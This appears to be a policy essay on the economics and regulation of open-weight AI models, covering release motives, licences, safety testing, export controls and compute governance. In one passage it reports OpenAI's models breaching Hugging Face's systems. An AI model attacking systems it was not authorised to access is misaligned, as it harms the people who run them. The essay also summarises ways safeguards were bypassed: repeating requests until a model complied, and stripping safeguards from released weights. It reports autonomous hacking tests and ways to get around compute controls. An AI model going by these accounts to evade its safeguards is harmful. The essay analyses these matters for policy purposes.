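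Zuckerberg's belief that concentrated power is dangerous would be a reason to publish Meta's best model, but Meta has kept Muse Wonder closed. Moonshot's decision to limit the hacking skills of K3.1 Pro fits a belief in safety better, since some customers would have valued those skills. But Moonshot also had to worry about American sanctions and might have limited the skills to avoid them.

### Recruitment

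Many researchers want to publish their work and see others use it, so an open developer may find it easier to hire them. Azoulay and colleagues listed hiring, reputation, influence over standards and improvements by outsiders as reasons a technology giant might open its models while its peers keep theirs closed.

Meta's early history gives this some support. In April 2022, seven months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Meta released the OPT family of language models with unusually detailed documentation, including its engineers' logbooks. Its openness therefore began before there was a profitable chatbot to undercut. But Meta did not make the weights of the largest OPT model public, and researchers can get credit from papers and code without releasing weights.

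Openness did make Meta's technology familiar to many potential recruits. The first Llama weights leaked online in March 2023, a week after Meta began taking requests for access. Azoulay and colleagues found that 30% of the language models that start-ups and academic groups had introduced by the end of that year were based on Llama or its direct descendants. Yet Meta turned away from openness in 2025, just as it was rebuilding its AI group, so attracting talent was probably not its main reason for being open.

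### Competition between the United States and China

American companies often defend open models as a response to China. Altman said of gpt-oss that he wanted the world to build on an open AI stack "created in the United States, based on democratic values", according to Fortune (2025). Zuckerberg wrote that the United States and its allies should lead in open-source AI, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*. In *Meta Reopens Its Models*, Futurum Group thinks Meta changed strategy so quickly that the move looks like a response to some event. It also reports that Chinese models had taken a large share of Hugging Face downloads while Llama stalled. By August 2026, developers had published more than 150,000 modified versions of Qwen models alone, according to Hugging Face figures that Xu and colleagues cite.

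OpenAI, Meta and Amazon all published models after strong Chinese releases, which fits a geopolitical motive. But a strong Chinese model also reduces what an American company can earn from a closed model of similar quality, whether or not the company cares about geopolitics.

Companies' views on a ban on Chinese models help show whether patriotism or cost drives their support for open weights. Companies that mainly want American models to win should welcome restrictions on Chinese ones. The letter appeals to American leadership, but Shepard (2026) notes that it mentions neither China nor Moonshot. Fortune (2026) reported that Michele Catasta, the president of Replit, which sells an AI tool for building software, warned that a ban would set an awful precedent. Replit benefits from cheap models wherever they come from. Companies like this may be sincerely patriotic, but cost is a better guide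 to the policies they support.

Chinese developers have a different reason to compete through openness. Foster suggests that open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen may help Chinese companies stay competitive under trade restrictions. He calls the general approach "strategic market openness". Because the term covers both commercial and non-commercial goals, almost any release would fit it, so it is useful for describing releases but not for predicting them.

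### Observations that would decide

Several explanations can be true at once, and most predict the same thing in the best-known cases. For each explanation, the table lists a prediction that distinguishes it from the others and an observation that would count against it.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary goods | Of two companies with equally good models, the one that earns more from other layers publishes more | OpenAI starts renting out computing power on a large scale but publishes no more than before |
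| Catching up | A company stops publishing when it takes the lead, whatever else it sells | Moonshot overtakes Anthropic and still publishes its best model |
| Beliefs about safety or power | Companies follow their stated principles even when this costs them money | A company withholds a model as too dangerous, then publishes a similar one when sales fall |
| Recruitment | Companies become more open when they need researchers most | Open developers have to pay as much as closed ones to hire the same people |
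| Competition with China | American companies respond more to a strong free Chinese model than to an equally good American one | They respond in the same way to both |

American restrictions on Chinese models would be an especially good test of why companies publish open models. If business interest is the main motive, Meta should publish less, because it could charge more for access to its models when there are fewer free substitutes. Nvidia and Amazon would have more reason to publish their own, because they would lose free models that bring customers to their chips and clouds. If the main motive is competition with China, all three should keep publishing, because Chinese models would still be available in the rest of the world. And if Meta publishes because it believes many people should have powerful AI, it should publish more when Americans have fewer open models.

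## What gets released, under which license and after which tests

A company that has decided to publish a model can still choose between its best model and an older one. It can include the training data or withhold it, exclude some users, and test the model thoroughly or hardly at all. Its business affects each of these choices, and not always toward more openness.

### How far behind the free models are

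A free model can hold down the price of a closed one even if it is weaker, as the example with two monopolists showed. A company with two models can therefore publish the weaker one, which limits what its competitors charge, and keep selling the stronger one. It loses only the customers for whom the weaker model is good enough. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5. On its index of general capability, the research group Epoch AI scores gpt-oss-120b at 140.8 and GPT-5 at 150.0.

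On that index, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, between January and May 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, puts the lag at about three months in October 2025.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time between its release and that of the earliest closed model that scored at least as high. For example, Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, so Kimi was at least five months behind by this method. But the confidence interval for Kimi's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so the average lag over many models is more reliable than the figure for any one of them. An open model with a short lag can also be much less capable than the best closed model. On the index yaroslavvb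 uses, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier, but it scored 51 when the best closed model scored 60.

The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated a lag of 6 to 7 months for hacking.

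On GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, Amazon reports scores of 86.2 for Ergo and 90.8 for Claude Opus 5.5. On the scientific tasks in Terminal-Bench Science, Ergo scored 21.3 and Opus 61.2. A free model like Ergo therefore limits what Anthropic can charge for office work much more than what it can charge for research.

Meta may have returned to open weights because competition from open models grew. That explanation works only if Muse Spark was ahead of them in April 2026, and it probably was. Epoch AI gave Muse Spark a score of 155.1 and GLM-5.1, an open model released the day before, 149.9, though the confidence intervals overlap. Open models had improved by the time Meta published the weights in October. Amazon reports scores on the programming test DeepSWE of 56.6 for Muse Spark Open and 69.5 for GLM 5.3, which Zhipu had announced in August.

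### Weights alone or the whole recipe

A cloud company can earn hosting fees from a model's weights alone, while Nvidia also gains when other companies use its data and code to train their own models. Amazon's licence for Ergo even forbids users from reconstructing the training data from the model, according to KIberblick.

Publishing the training data carries extra risks. Competitors can use a good dataset in their own models, and authors can check whether it contains their books. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books makes the second risk hard to ignore. A sponsor that doesn't benefit when others train new models has little reason to accept either risk.

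Few outsiders could repeat the training even with the full recipe. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) points out that programmers can donate their time to open-source software, but training a model also takes a lot of hardware and energy. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, nevertheless calls open models a lifeline for academic research.

The data would also help people check safety claims. Moonshot says it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. People who have only the weights must infer from the model's behaviour what remains, instead of searching the data for it.

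### Whom the licences exclude

OpenAI released gpt-oss and Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence. Anyone may use, change and sell the model if they pass on the licence and mark the files they have changed. The licence bans no specific uses, but a user who sues claiming that the model infringes a patent loses the patent rights the licence grants. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), GLM-5.2 came out under the MIT licence, which is similarly permissive.

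Llama's licence is free for nearly everyone, but the largest technology companies need Meta's permission, which Meta may refuse. A company needs permission to use a Llama version if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before that version came out. This covers companies such as Google and Apple. A start-up that passes 700 million users later keeps its rights to the version it already uses. Meta also does not license Llama 4, which can process images as well as text, to companies based in the European Union, although Europeans may use products that others build with the model.

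Ergo's licence limits hosts instead, so the two licences treat the same company differently.

| Company | Apache 2.0 | Llama 4 | Ergo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host with $21 million in annual revenue | Free | Free | Needs Amazon's agreement |
| Social network with a billion users, for its own app | Free | Needs Meta's permission | Free |
| American bank, for its own staff | Free | Free | Free |
| German software company, for its own product | Free | No licence | Free |

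Each sponsor restricts the companies that compete with it in its main business. Meta restricts other owners of very popular applications, Amazon restricts other hosts, and Moonshot, which sells access to its own models, asks large hosts for a share of their revenue. OpenAI could let everyone use gpt-oss because it was about to sell a much better model.

Licences can also restrict what people do with a model. According to KIberblick, Ergo's licence requires human oversight for decisions about credit, medicine, employment and law. Amazon says it has not designed or tested the model for uses that the EU AI Act classifies as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants. The licence forbids users to bypass the model's safeguards, but by the day after the release, people were already sharing versions on Hugging Face that bypassed them. A bank will avoid such a version because it could lose a lawsuit,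 but the risk of breaching a contract won't deter a criminal who is already planning to break into a company's network.

### Testing before and after release

In 2025, twelve developers had published policies for managing severe risks from their models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They included Amazon, Meta and Nvidia, but no Chinese developers.

Amazon's policy covers weapons of mass destruction, hacking and the automation of AI research. If a model crosses a critical threshold in any of these areas, Amazon has to add safeguards or pause deployment. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) assesses one of Amazon's closed models under this policy. The 12 benchmarks on which Amazon compares Ergo with other models all measure useful work, so they cannot replace such an assessment.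 An assessment of Ergo would have to meet a higher standard, because people can remove the safeguards from an open model.

Severe risks are a less urgent concern for Nvidia's models so far. Nemotron 3 Ultra solved 4.1% of Amazon's own programming tasks, compared with 65.4% for Ergo, and a model that does poorly at ordinary programming is unlikely to be exceptionally good at hacking. These risks will become more urgent if Nvidia achieves its aim of bringing open models to the frontier.

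Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework describes how the company develops and deploys frontier models. As an additional check, Zuckerberg promised in August 2026 that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release meets them, Axios reported. This would let people outside the product teams object, but the public can judge how strict the review is only if Meta publishes the criteria and the results.

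Moonshot published a test of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, but it designed the test itself. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) planned to independently test the earlier Kimi K3 once Moonshot had published the weights. A bad result at that point can warn defenders but can no longer stop the release.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the method, which the institute had already used on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each model got five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. It also had to attack simulated company networks, one of which had about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on the short tasks and got as far as the older Opus 4.5 in that network. AISI concluded that the open models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months for most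 of 2025.

The models' safeguards hardly affected the tests. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, so the testers repeated the request until it complied. At list prices, a long attack on a network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder. However, AISI did not tune the open models for the tasks, as a determined attacker might.

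The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2. CAISI found that the model's hacking skills were similar to those of Opus 4.6 but far below those of the strongest closed American models. It also found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks, and that it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models in the comparison.

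Tests at release also don't cover what people do with the weights later. Zhipu made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and said, in a statement quoted by noze, that all the gains came from further training. Anyone with enough skill and compute could have tried to improve the published GLM-5.2 weights in a similar way.

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the improved model, GLM-5.3, had used published security fixes for Firefox to build working attacks before users received the fixes. Each attack cost about $1,000. The July letter compared open weights to open-source software, but in this case the model located the flaws from the software's public fixes.

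### Who pays for misuse

If a company releases a model that somebody uses to attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm. Economists call this an externality, a harm or benefit to people who had no part in the decision. The company therefore has too little reason to test the model or hold it back.

In the example with two monopolists, suppose a free model costs the compute seller $600 per period. The compute seller gains $789 after paying for it. Users gain too, but the model seller loses its profit, so the combined net gain for the two sellers and users is only $372. If misuse causes $500 of damage per period to other people, the release leaves society $128 worse off, even though the compute seller still gains.

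The sponsor may also have too little reason to release a model. Because of free riding, a company with 30% of compute profits would not pay $600 for this one, even if nobody ever misused it. Externalities therefore make profit a poor guide to which models are worth publishing, but they do not prove that companies publish too many.

Testing has the same problem. If a company delays a release by a month to test for biological risks, it loses a month of extra sales, while most of the benefit goes to people who might otherwise have been harmed. Zuckerberg has argued that a policy causing even a month's delay could endanger American leadership in AI. He may be right about the competition, but his company would also bear much of the cost of the delay.

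Developers of closed models don't pay for all the harm they cause either, but victims can more easily hold them responsible. Artzi notes that Hugging Face could turn to OpenAI after OpenAI's models broke into its systems, and that it proposed a settlement worth $100 million. If a criminal had used a modified open model on rented machines, Hugging Face might never have found anyone to ask for compensation. Artzi also argues that imperfect safeguards are worth having, just as locking a gun in a cabinet is better than leaving it on a table.

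A sponsor can reply that its release adds little danger if similar weights are already available. Amazon could argue this about Ergo, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was already free and did better on most public tests. The argument is weaker for the first open model to reach a new level of capability. It can also lead to a race in which every developer sees no point in waiting because it expects another to release a dangerous model soon.

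### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face from July 9 to July 13, 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, according to Fortune (2026). Most of the models' roughly 17,600 actions achieved nothing individually, but together the actions gradually gave the models access. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

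Closed models had refused to help with the analysis because it involved large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code. Running GLM 5.2 on its own machines also let Hugging Face keep the attacker's data in-house, according to its account in The Stack. This is good evidence that an open model can help defenders when closed ones refuse. The case that an open model stopped the attack is weaker. Nvidia suggested this when it credited GLM with helping to contain the intrusion, but Hugging Face credits GLM with the forensic analysis.

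GLM was useful partly because it didn't refuse requests to work with malicious code, but this also helps attackers. When CAISI tested the same model, its safeguards didn't stop it from helping to build attacks. The breach therefore can't show whether defenders or attackers gain more from open weights.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thinks defenders gain more than attackers, because a system that stops one attack can stop millions of others. Henry Papadatos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences. Both could be right about different organisations. Hugging Face had engineers who could set up a large model during an emergency, but few hospitals have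 such engineers.

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a period in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. But this works only if the closed models' safeguards allow this work. Giving verified security teams less restricted versions would make the lag more useful to defenders and weaken one argument for releasing dangerous capabilities openly.

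### What regulators can still do after a release

According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks covers certain closed frontier models but not open ones. Yet review before release matters more for open models, because their developers cannot withdraw them later. Leaving them out also gives a company that wants to avoid scrutiny a small extra reason to release its models openly.

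The mandatory tests that Amodei supported in his July statement for Anthropic would close this gap because they would cover both open and closed models. He pointed to industry proposals that would exempt weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities. If a law requires approval before release, the regulator has to decide whether to test an open model with its safeguards in place or removed. Testing it only with safeguards in place would make many open models look safer than they are.

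Legislators could also make developers liable for some of the damage their models cause. That would give sponsors a financial reason to test more carefully, but courts would have to decide how much responsibility the original developer bears after someone else retrains the model. A small developer might be unable to pay for the damage from a serious attack, so liability would influence Amazon or Meta more than a start-up with few assets.

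## Do open weights get around controls on computing power?

Nobody can take back published weights, but anyone who downloads them still needs chips to run them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) made what became the standard case for governing AI through compute. It relied on the same features of chips that make export limits possible, and added that large data centres are easy to find. A trained model is much harder to find or measure, and data and algorithms are hard to control once published.

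Sastry and colleagues wrote that a single copy of a model can run on so little compute that it is extremely difficult to tell which computers are running it. They also expected people to share weights online or steal them. They saw this as a reason to control compute before a model exists, because rules about using the model would come too late.

The ease of copying weights limits what compute controls can achieve, but it doesn't refute the case for them. Controls on chips can keep others from having a dangerous model as long as every developer able to train one keeps it closed. Once a single developer publishes the weights, chip controls can no longer limit who has the model, though they can still limit how much each user can do with it.

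### What it takes to train Ergo and to run it

Amazon's Ergo shows how large the difference between training and use is. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token of training data: two to calculate the model's prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Ergo has 55 billion active parameters. Assuming Amazon trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the training took 6 × 55 billion × 30 trillion = 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations.

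Running the model takes only two operations per active parameter for each token, so generating a billion tokens takes 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations, 90,000 times fewer than training. At Amazon's price, those billion tokens cost $3,000.

The user also needs enough memory to hold the model. At four bits each, 1.1 trillion parameters take up 550 GB. Amazon's version is larger, at 626 GB, mainly because compressed models usually keep their most sensitive parts at higher precision. It still fits into the 1,130 GB of memory on a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. The 16-bit version takes up 2.22 TB, according to TrustList's *Ergo launch*, which is too large for that server.

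Newer chips have more memory. In *Ornith 1.5 397B MXFP4*, the Hugging Face user truespirit describes fitting a 397-billion-parameter model on a single AMD chip with 288 GB. Three such chips could hold Ergo's weights, and eight could hold the 1.56 TB of Kimi K3, Moonshot's much larger model.

An eight-chip H200 server can perform at most about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 40% of that speed, which is realistic for training, it would need 99 years to match Ergo's training run. Training Ergo in 90 days would take about 400 of these servers, or 3,200 chips, plus more for experiments. But a single server running the trained model can generate a billion tokens in a little over two days if it can process 5,000 tokens per second across all its users.

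### Limits on chip exports

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sets the limits using total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The main category of controlled chips starts at a TPP of 4,800, and Nvidia's H200 has about 15,800.

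A shortage of chips can delay a new model or force its developer to make it smaller. But once somebody else has published a good model, a company in China needs far fewer chips to benefit from it than to train its own. If customs officers catch nine out of ten smuggled servers, a group that sends ten can expect to receive one, which is enough to run Ergo. A developer training such a model in 90 days would have to send 4,000 servers to receive the 400 it needs.

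Export limits still restrict how many people in China can use a published model at once, as Moonshot found when it ran short of capacity for Kimi K3. But the limits don't restrict a criminal group elsewhere that can legally buy or rent the same chips.

### How distillation saves chips

A developer that distils a stronger model can also benefit from chips it never imports. Without a stronger model to learn from, a model learning to solve hard programming tasks may have to attempt each one many times. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, the developer has to run about 100 attempts to get one useful example. The stronger model may supply that example on the first attempt, using chips in its seller's data centre.

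At the price of Claude Opus 5.5, 10 billion tokens of answers would cost a developer $200,000. Training a model of Ergo's size once on those tokens would take 3.3 × 10²¹ operations, 1/3,000 as many as the original training run. The developer still needs a capable model to start from, so distillation replaces only part of the later training.

In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei wrote that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, but can't help them match or pass it. That limit is plausible for a model that only imitates, because it has nothing to copy where its teacher fails. A developer can train the model further by other means, but that requires more of the developer's own compute.

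Kimi K3 is the best-known disputed case. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Anthropic's models, and that Moonshot denies it. An accusation from a senior official is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish how much Claude contributed to K3. Account records could show that Moonshot collected Claude's answers on a large scale, but measuring how much computing those answers saved would require comparing K3 with a version trained without them.

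K3's performance doesn't settle the matter either. It is close to that of the older Claude Opus 4.8, a level a developer might reach by copying Claude or by doing skilled research of its own. The case is therefore weak evidence about how much distillation saves. Distillation clearly works, though, since Meta openly used it to make its small Muse Glimmer models from the larger Muse Spark.

Open weights make distillation impossible to police. The seller of a closed model can look for and block accounts that send millions of suspiciously systematic requests, but anyone with enough chips can run K3 privately and collect as many answers as they like. Publishing a large model therefore gives other developers a cheap way to make smaller ones, some of which will run on machines that no export rule covers.

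### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to control the weights of the most advanced models as well as chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, required a licence to export advanced chips to any country. Companies based in the United States or 18 close partners, such as Japan and Germany, did not need a licence if they certified that they met certain conditions. The existing restrictions on China stayed in place. Most other countries received a quota of chips for 2025 to 2027, with larger amounts for data centres that met security standards.

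The rule also created an export category for weights, 4E091. It covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, about ten times Ergo's assumed total. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*, it did not cover weights freely available to the public. A developer would have needed a licence to send a closed model's weights to a company in Brazil, but not to publish them openly.

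The Bureau said the exemption followed its general practice. American export law mostly does not cover published information, and a licence requirement for something anyone can download would be hard to enforce. But the Bureau also warned in the rule that stolen weights could spread instantly, and published weights spread just as fast.

Open models also determined which closed models needed a licence. The rule exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced open model. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes how this limit would "float upwards". If a developer had released an open model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, every closed model trained with fewer would have become exempt.

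This has some logic, because there is little point in guarding a closed model when a foreign army can download an equally good open one. But the number of operations measures how much computing went into a model, not how capable it is, so a wasteful open model could have freed much more capable closed ones from control. A company that disliked the limit could also have raised it for the whole industry by publishing one very large model.

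None of this happened, because the rule never took full effect. Two days before the compliance deadline of May 15, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said would have stifled innovation and harmed diplomatic relations, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. The older limits on chips for China remained. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* noted that the Bureau had not specifically said what would happen to the control on weights.

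Eighteen months later, on November 19, 2026, a new rule formally removed the category for weights along with most of the diffusion rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This changed nothing for open weights. Developers of closed models no longer face the security conditions that the diffusion rule would have attached to copies of their weights stored abroad, though they still have strong commercial reasons to protect them.

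### Checks on cloud customers

A company that can't import chips may be able to rent them in another country. The diffusion rule made some foreign chip buyers promise not to rent companies from outside the partner countries enough computing power to train a controlled model. It did not restrict access to finished models through applications or paid interfaces, which is the access used for distillation. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* pointed out that after the government dropped the rule, no American export control would restrict the rental of computing power.

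The November 2026 rule partly closes this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip limits by using data centres in third countries. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies based in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to qualifying American buyers. The bureau cites the risk that chips sold there will end up elsewhere.

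The 12,000,000 limit is equivalent to about 760 H200 chips, or 95 servers. Running at 40% of peak speed, they would complete Ergo's assumed training run in a little over a year. A run ten times as large, at the threshold of the old weights control, would take more than ten years. The limit can therefore keep a Chinese developer from training a frontier model in a single foreign data centre, but it still allows the developer to train smaller models and improve existing ones.

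Data centres count together if their operators link them to work as one system. As Morrison Foerster describes the rule, it seems a developer could get around this by renting 700 chips in each of several unconnected data centres. That would be inconvenient for one large training run, since the chips have to exchange results constantly, but it wouldn't hinder running copies of a published model, because the copies can work independently.

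The rule restricts inference as well as training. Even so, 95 servers running Ergo could still process 41 billion tokens a day at 5,000 tokens per second each. A small group that needs one server is far below the limit, and a criminal company based outside the listed countries isn't covered.

Cloud companies could verify the identity of smaller customers too, and they can cut off anyone they catch misusing a model. To catch more misuse, they would have to monitor what customers do on rented machines. Sastry and colleagues warned that such monitoring raises privacy concerns, and that data centres also run a lot of work unrelated to AI. Customers can avoid this monitoring by buying their own servers.

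### Training thresholds and the EU AI Act

Regulators use training thresholds to decide which models need special scrutiny, based on the amount of computing used to train them. The thresholds don't limit how many chips anyone can have. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce any serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft.

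Ergo would be 1% below this threshold if Amazon trained it on 30 trillion tokens, and above it at 30.4 trillion. Reinforcement learning also counts as training, so Ergo may well have exceeded the threshold, but outsiders can't tell without knowing how Amazon trained it.

The Act exempts free and open-source models from some duties, mainly supplying technical documentation to regulators and to companies that build on the model. Their developers must still respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, so above the threshold an open model has the same duties as a closed one. Even below the threshold, Ergo might not qualify for the exemption. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission said that a licence isn't open source if it requires some commercial users to get separate permission, as Amazon's does for large hosts.

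Before release, the threshold can make a developer look for dangerous abilities while the developer can still address them. After release, the Commission can ask the developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Law-abiding European hosts would probably stop offering it, but copies on other people's machines would keep working.

The threshold also does little about later changes to a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, somebody who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Ergo, that would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The distillation example above used a thousandth of that, yet could noticeably change what the model does. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) similarly argues that compute-based rules organise the duties of companies that train the most advanced models, but offer fewer ways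 to control small open models that people adapt and run on consumer hardware. Its example is Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, which appeared in February 2026 along with compressed versions for local use. Some uses of such models may still fall under rules for the finished product.

Training compute is also only a rough guide to ability. NVIDIA (2026) lists 55 billion active parameters for Nemotron 3 Ultra, the same as Ergo, so both models need about the same compute per training token. Yet Ergo solved most of Amazon's own programming tasks and Nemotron solved hardly any. Nvidia may have used fewer tokens, and the tasks come from Amazon's businesses, but such a large difference suggests that data and training methods matter a lot.

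*Beyond Training* (2026) finds growing agreement among researchers that thresholds are useful for deciding which models to examine first but can't be the whole system. The underlying problem, it says, is that compute governance, "as currently practised, is a governance of training." A developer can stay below a training threshold and make up some of the difference by letting the model compute longer on each answer.

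### Mechanisms built into chips

If chips could enforce rules, regulators would not need to trust every buyer or cloud company. The simplest proposal is for a chip to prove roughly where it is. A computer at a known location sends the chip a coded message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that nobody can easily extract. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres from that computer. If a chip sold to a data centre in Texas can never reply this quickly to a computer near there, it is probably somewhere else.

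Because such a check doesn't depend on what the chip is doing, it could reveal smuggling before or after a model's release, but it can't show whether the chip is being used by a hospital or an attacker.

Engineers could also design chips that cannot be linked into large, fast networks. Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips to exchange results, so this limit could prevent unauthorised training without affecting ordinary use. But once a model's weights are released, the limit would not stop anyone from running them on eight chips.

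The strictest proposal is a chip that stops working unless its owner regularly obtains a new digital licence. A regulator or manufacturer could refuse to renew an attacker's licence, even if the attacker owned both the chips and the weights, but somebody would first have to identify the attacker. Of the four kinds of control, this comes closest to acting on an open model after release. It would be risky, because whoever controlled the licences, or stole the keys, could shut down a power company or a foreign government's data centre.

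Recognising a forbidden model on the chip would be harder still. The weights change when a user compresses or retrains a model, so a list of known files would quickly become useless. *Beyond Training* proposes to sort ways of governing inference into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and to rate how ready the technology is for each. It builds on Ansari's earlier survey of 20 hardware mechanisms. Even a mechanism that is ready for use would at first affect only new chips, unless a software update could add it to old ones. Old chips that can run Ergo will remain useful for years.

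### When answers take more computing

So far the comparison favours the view that open weights defeat compute controls. The best counterargument is that using a model well takes more and more compute. Developers improve results by letting a model reason for longer, try a task many times or work as a team of agents. *Beyond Training* notes that the compute this takes can sometimes rival a small training run. Somebody who downloads K3 but has only one server may get much less from it than a company with 10,000.

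*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that differences between frontier models often become clearer when testers allow a lot of compute. It also warns that a model may appear to stop improving only because the test lacks a good way for it to use more compute. A test that uses little compute can therefore understate what a well-equipped user could do with published weights.

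However, the same trend can help people with weaker models. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) argues that extra inference lets smaller models match larger ones, within limits. Attackers might then use a freely available model instead of trying to get around a closed model's safeguards. Extra inference makes chips more valuable after a model is released, but it also increases the number of models that could be dangerous. Which effect matters more depends on how much compute the dangerous task needs.

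Hacking with AI has not taken much computing power so far. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published the results of an attack on Zero Energy, a simulated network of a company doing sensitive research. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network followed many standard security practices, and the institute had not planted a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the median cost at $168. The cheapest attempt cost about $50 and took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra had a median cost of $429.

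The test may understate the difficulty of a real attack. No security team was watching, the network was smaller than most corporate ones, and a mistake in the setup gave the models more access than the institute intended. But the institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to reassess their defences now.

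Both Astra models are closed, but the institute tested them with their safeguards against hacking switched off. The results are therefore a useful guide to what an equally capable open model could do, since users could remove its safeguards. If open models stay six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, one could reach this level by about the middle of 2027.

At Ergo's price of $1 per million input tokens, $168 pays for 168 million tokens. If an open model of Ergo's size could do the same work with that many tokens, an attack would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than 1/500,000 of the number needed for training. One server could finish it in a little over nine hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, failed every attempt on the same network. The institute thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, but a better model mattered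 more in this test than access to thousands of chips.

Compute matters much more if the attacker wants to do the same thing many times. The table uses Ergo's size and the speeds assumed above.

| Task | Eight-chip servers needed |
|---|---|
| Train the model in 90 days | 400 |
| Carry out one attack like those in the test within a day | 1 |
| Carry out 10,000 such attacks within 30 days | 130 |
| Read 10,000 tokens a day from each of 100 million people | 2,300 |

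No realistic limit on chips would prevent a single attack. But 10,000 attacks in a month would take more than the 95 servers that the November rule allows a data centre to provide to Chinese companies without a licence. The attacks would cost about $1.7 million at Ergo's prices, which a successful ransomware gang might afford, so the difficulty would be renting that many servers unnoticed. Cloud companies have a better chance of spotting a customer who rents 130 servers than one who rents just one.

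Mass surveillance would take even more chips. To have Ergo read the messages of 100 million people, a government would need about 18,500, more than it could easily smuggle. But it could screen the messages with a smaller model and use Ergo only for the ones that model flagged. A model with a tenth of the active parameters would need roughly a tenth of the computing power.

Biological weapons are at the other extreme. Sastry and colleagues pointed out that a model can cause harm out of proportion to how much it is used, because somebody could produce the design of a new pathogen once and then share it. Laboratory work might remain difficult, but a limit on chips would not make it harder. If a model could provide the missing knowledge in a few million tokens, the only ways to keep that knowledge from people who want to misuse it would be not to publish the model or not to train that ability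 into it.

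## Will companies that profit from open models support controls on computing power?

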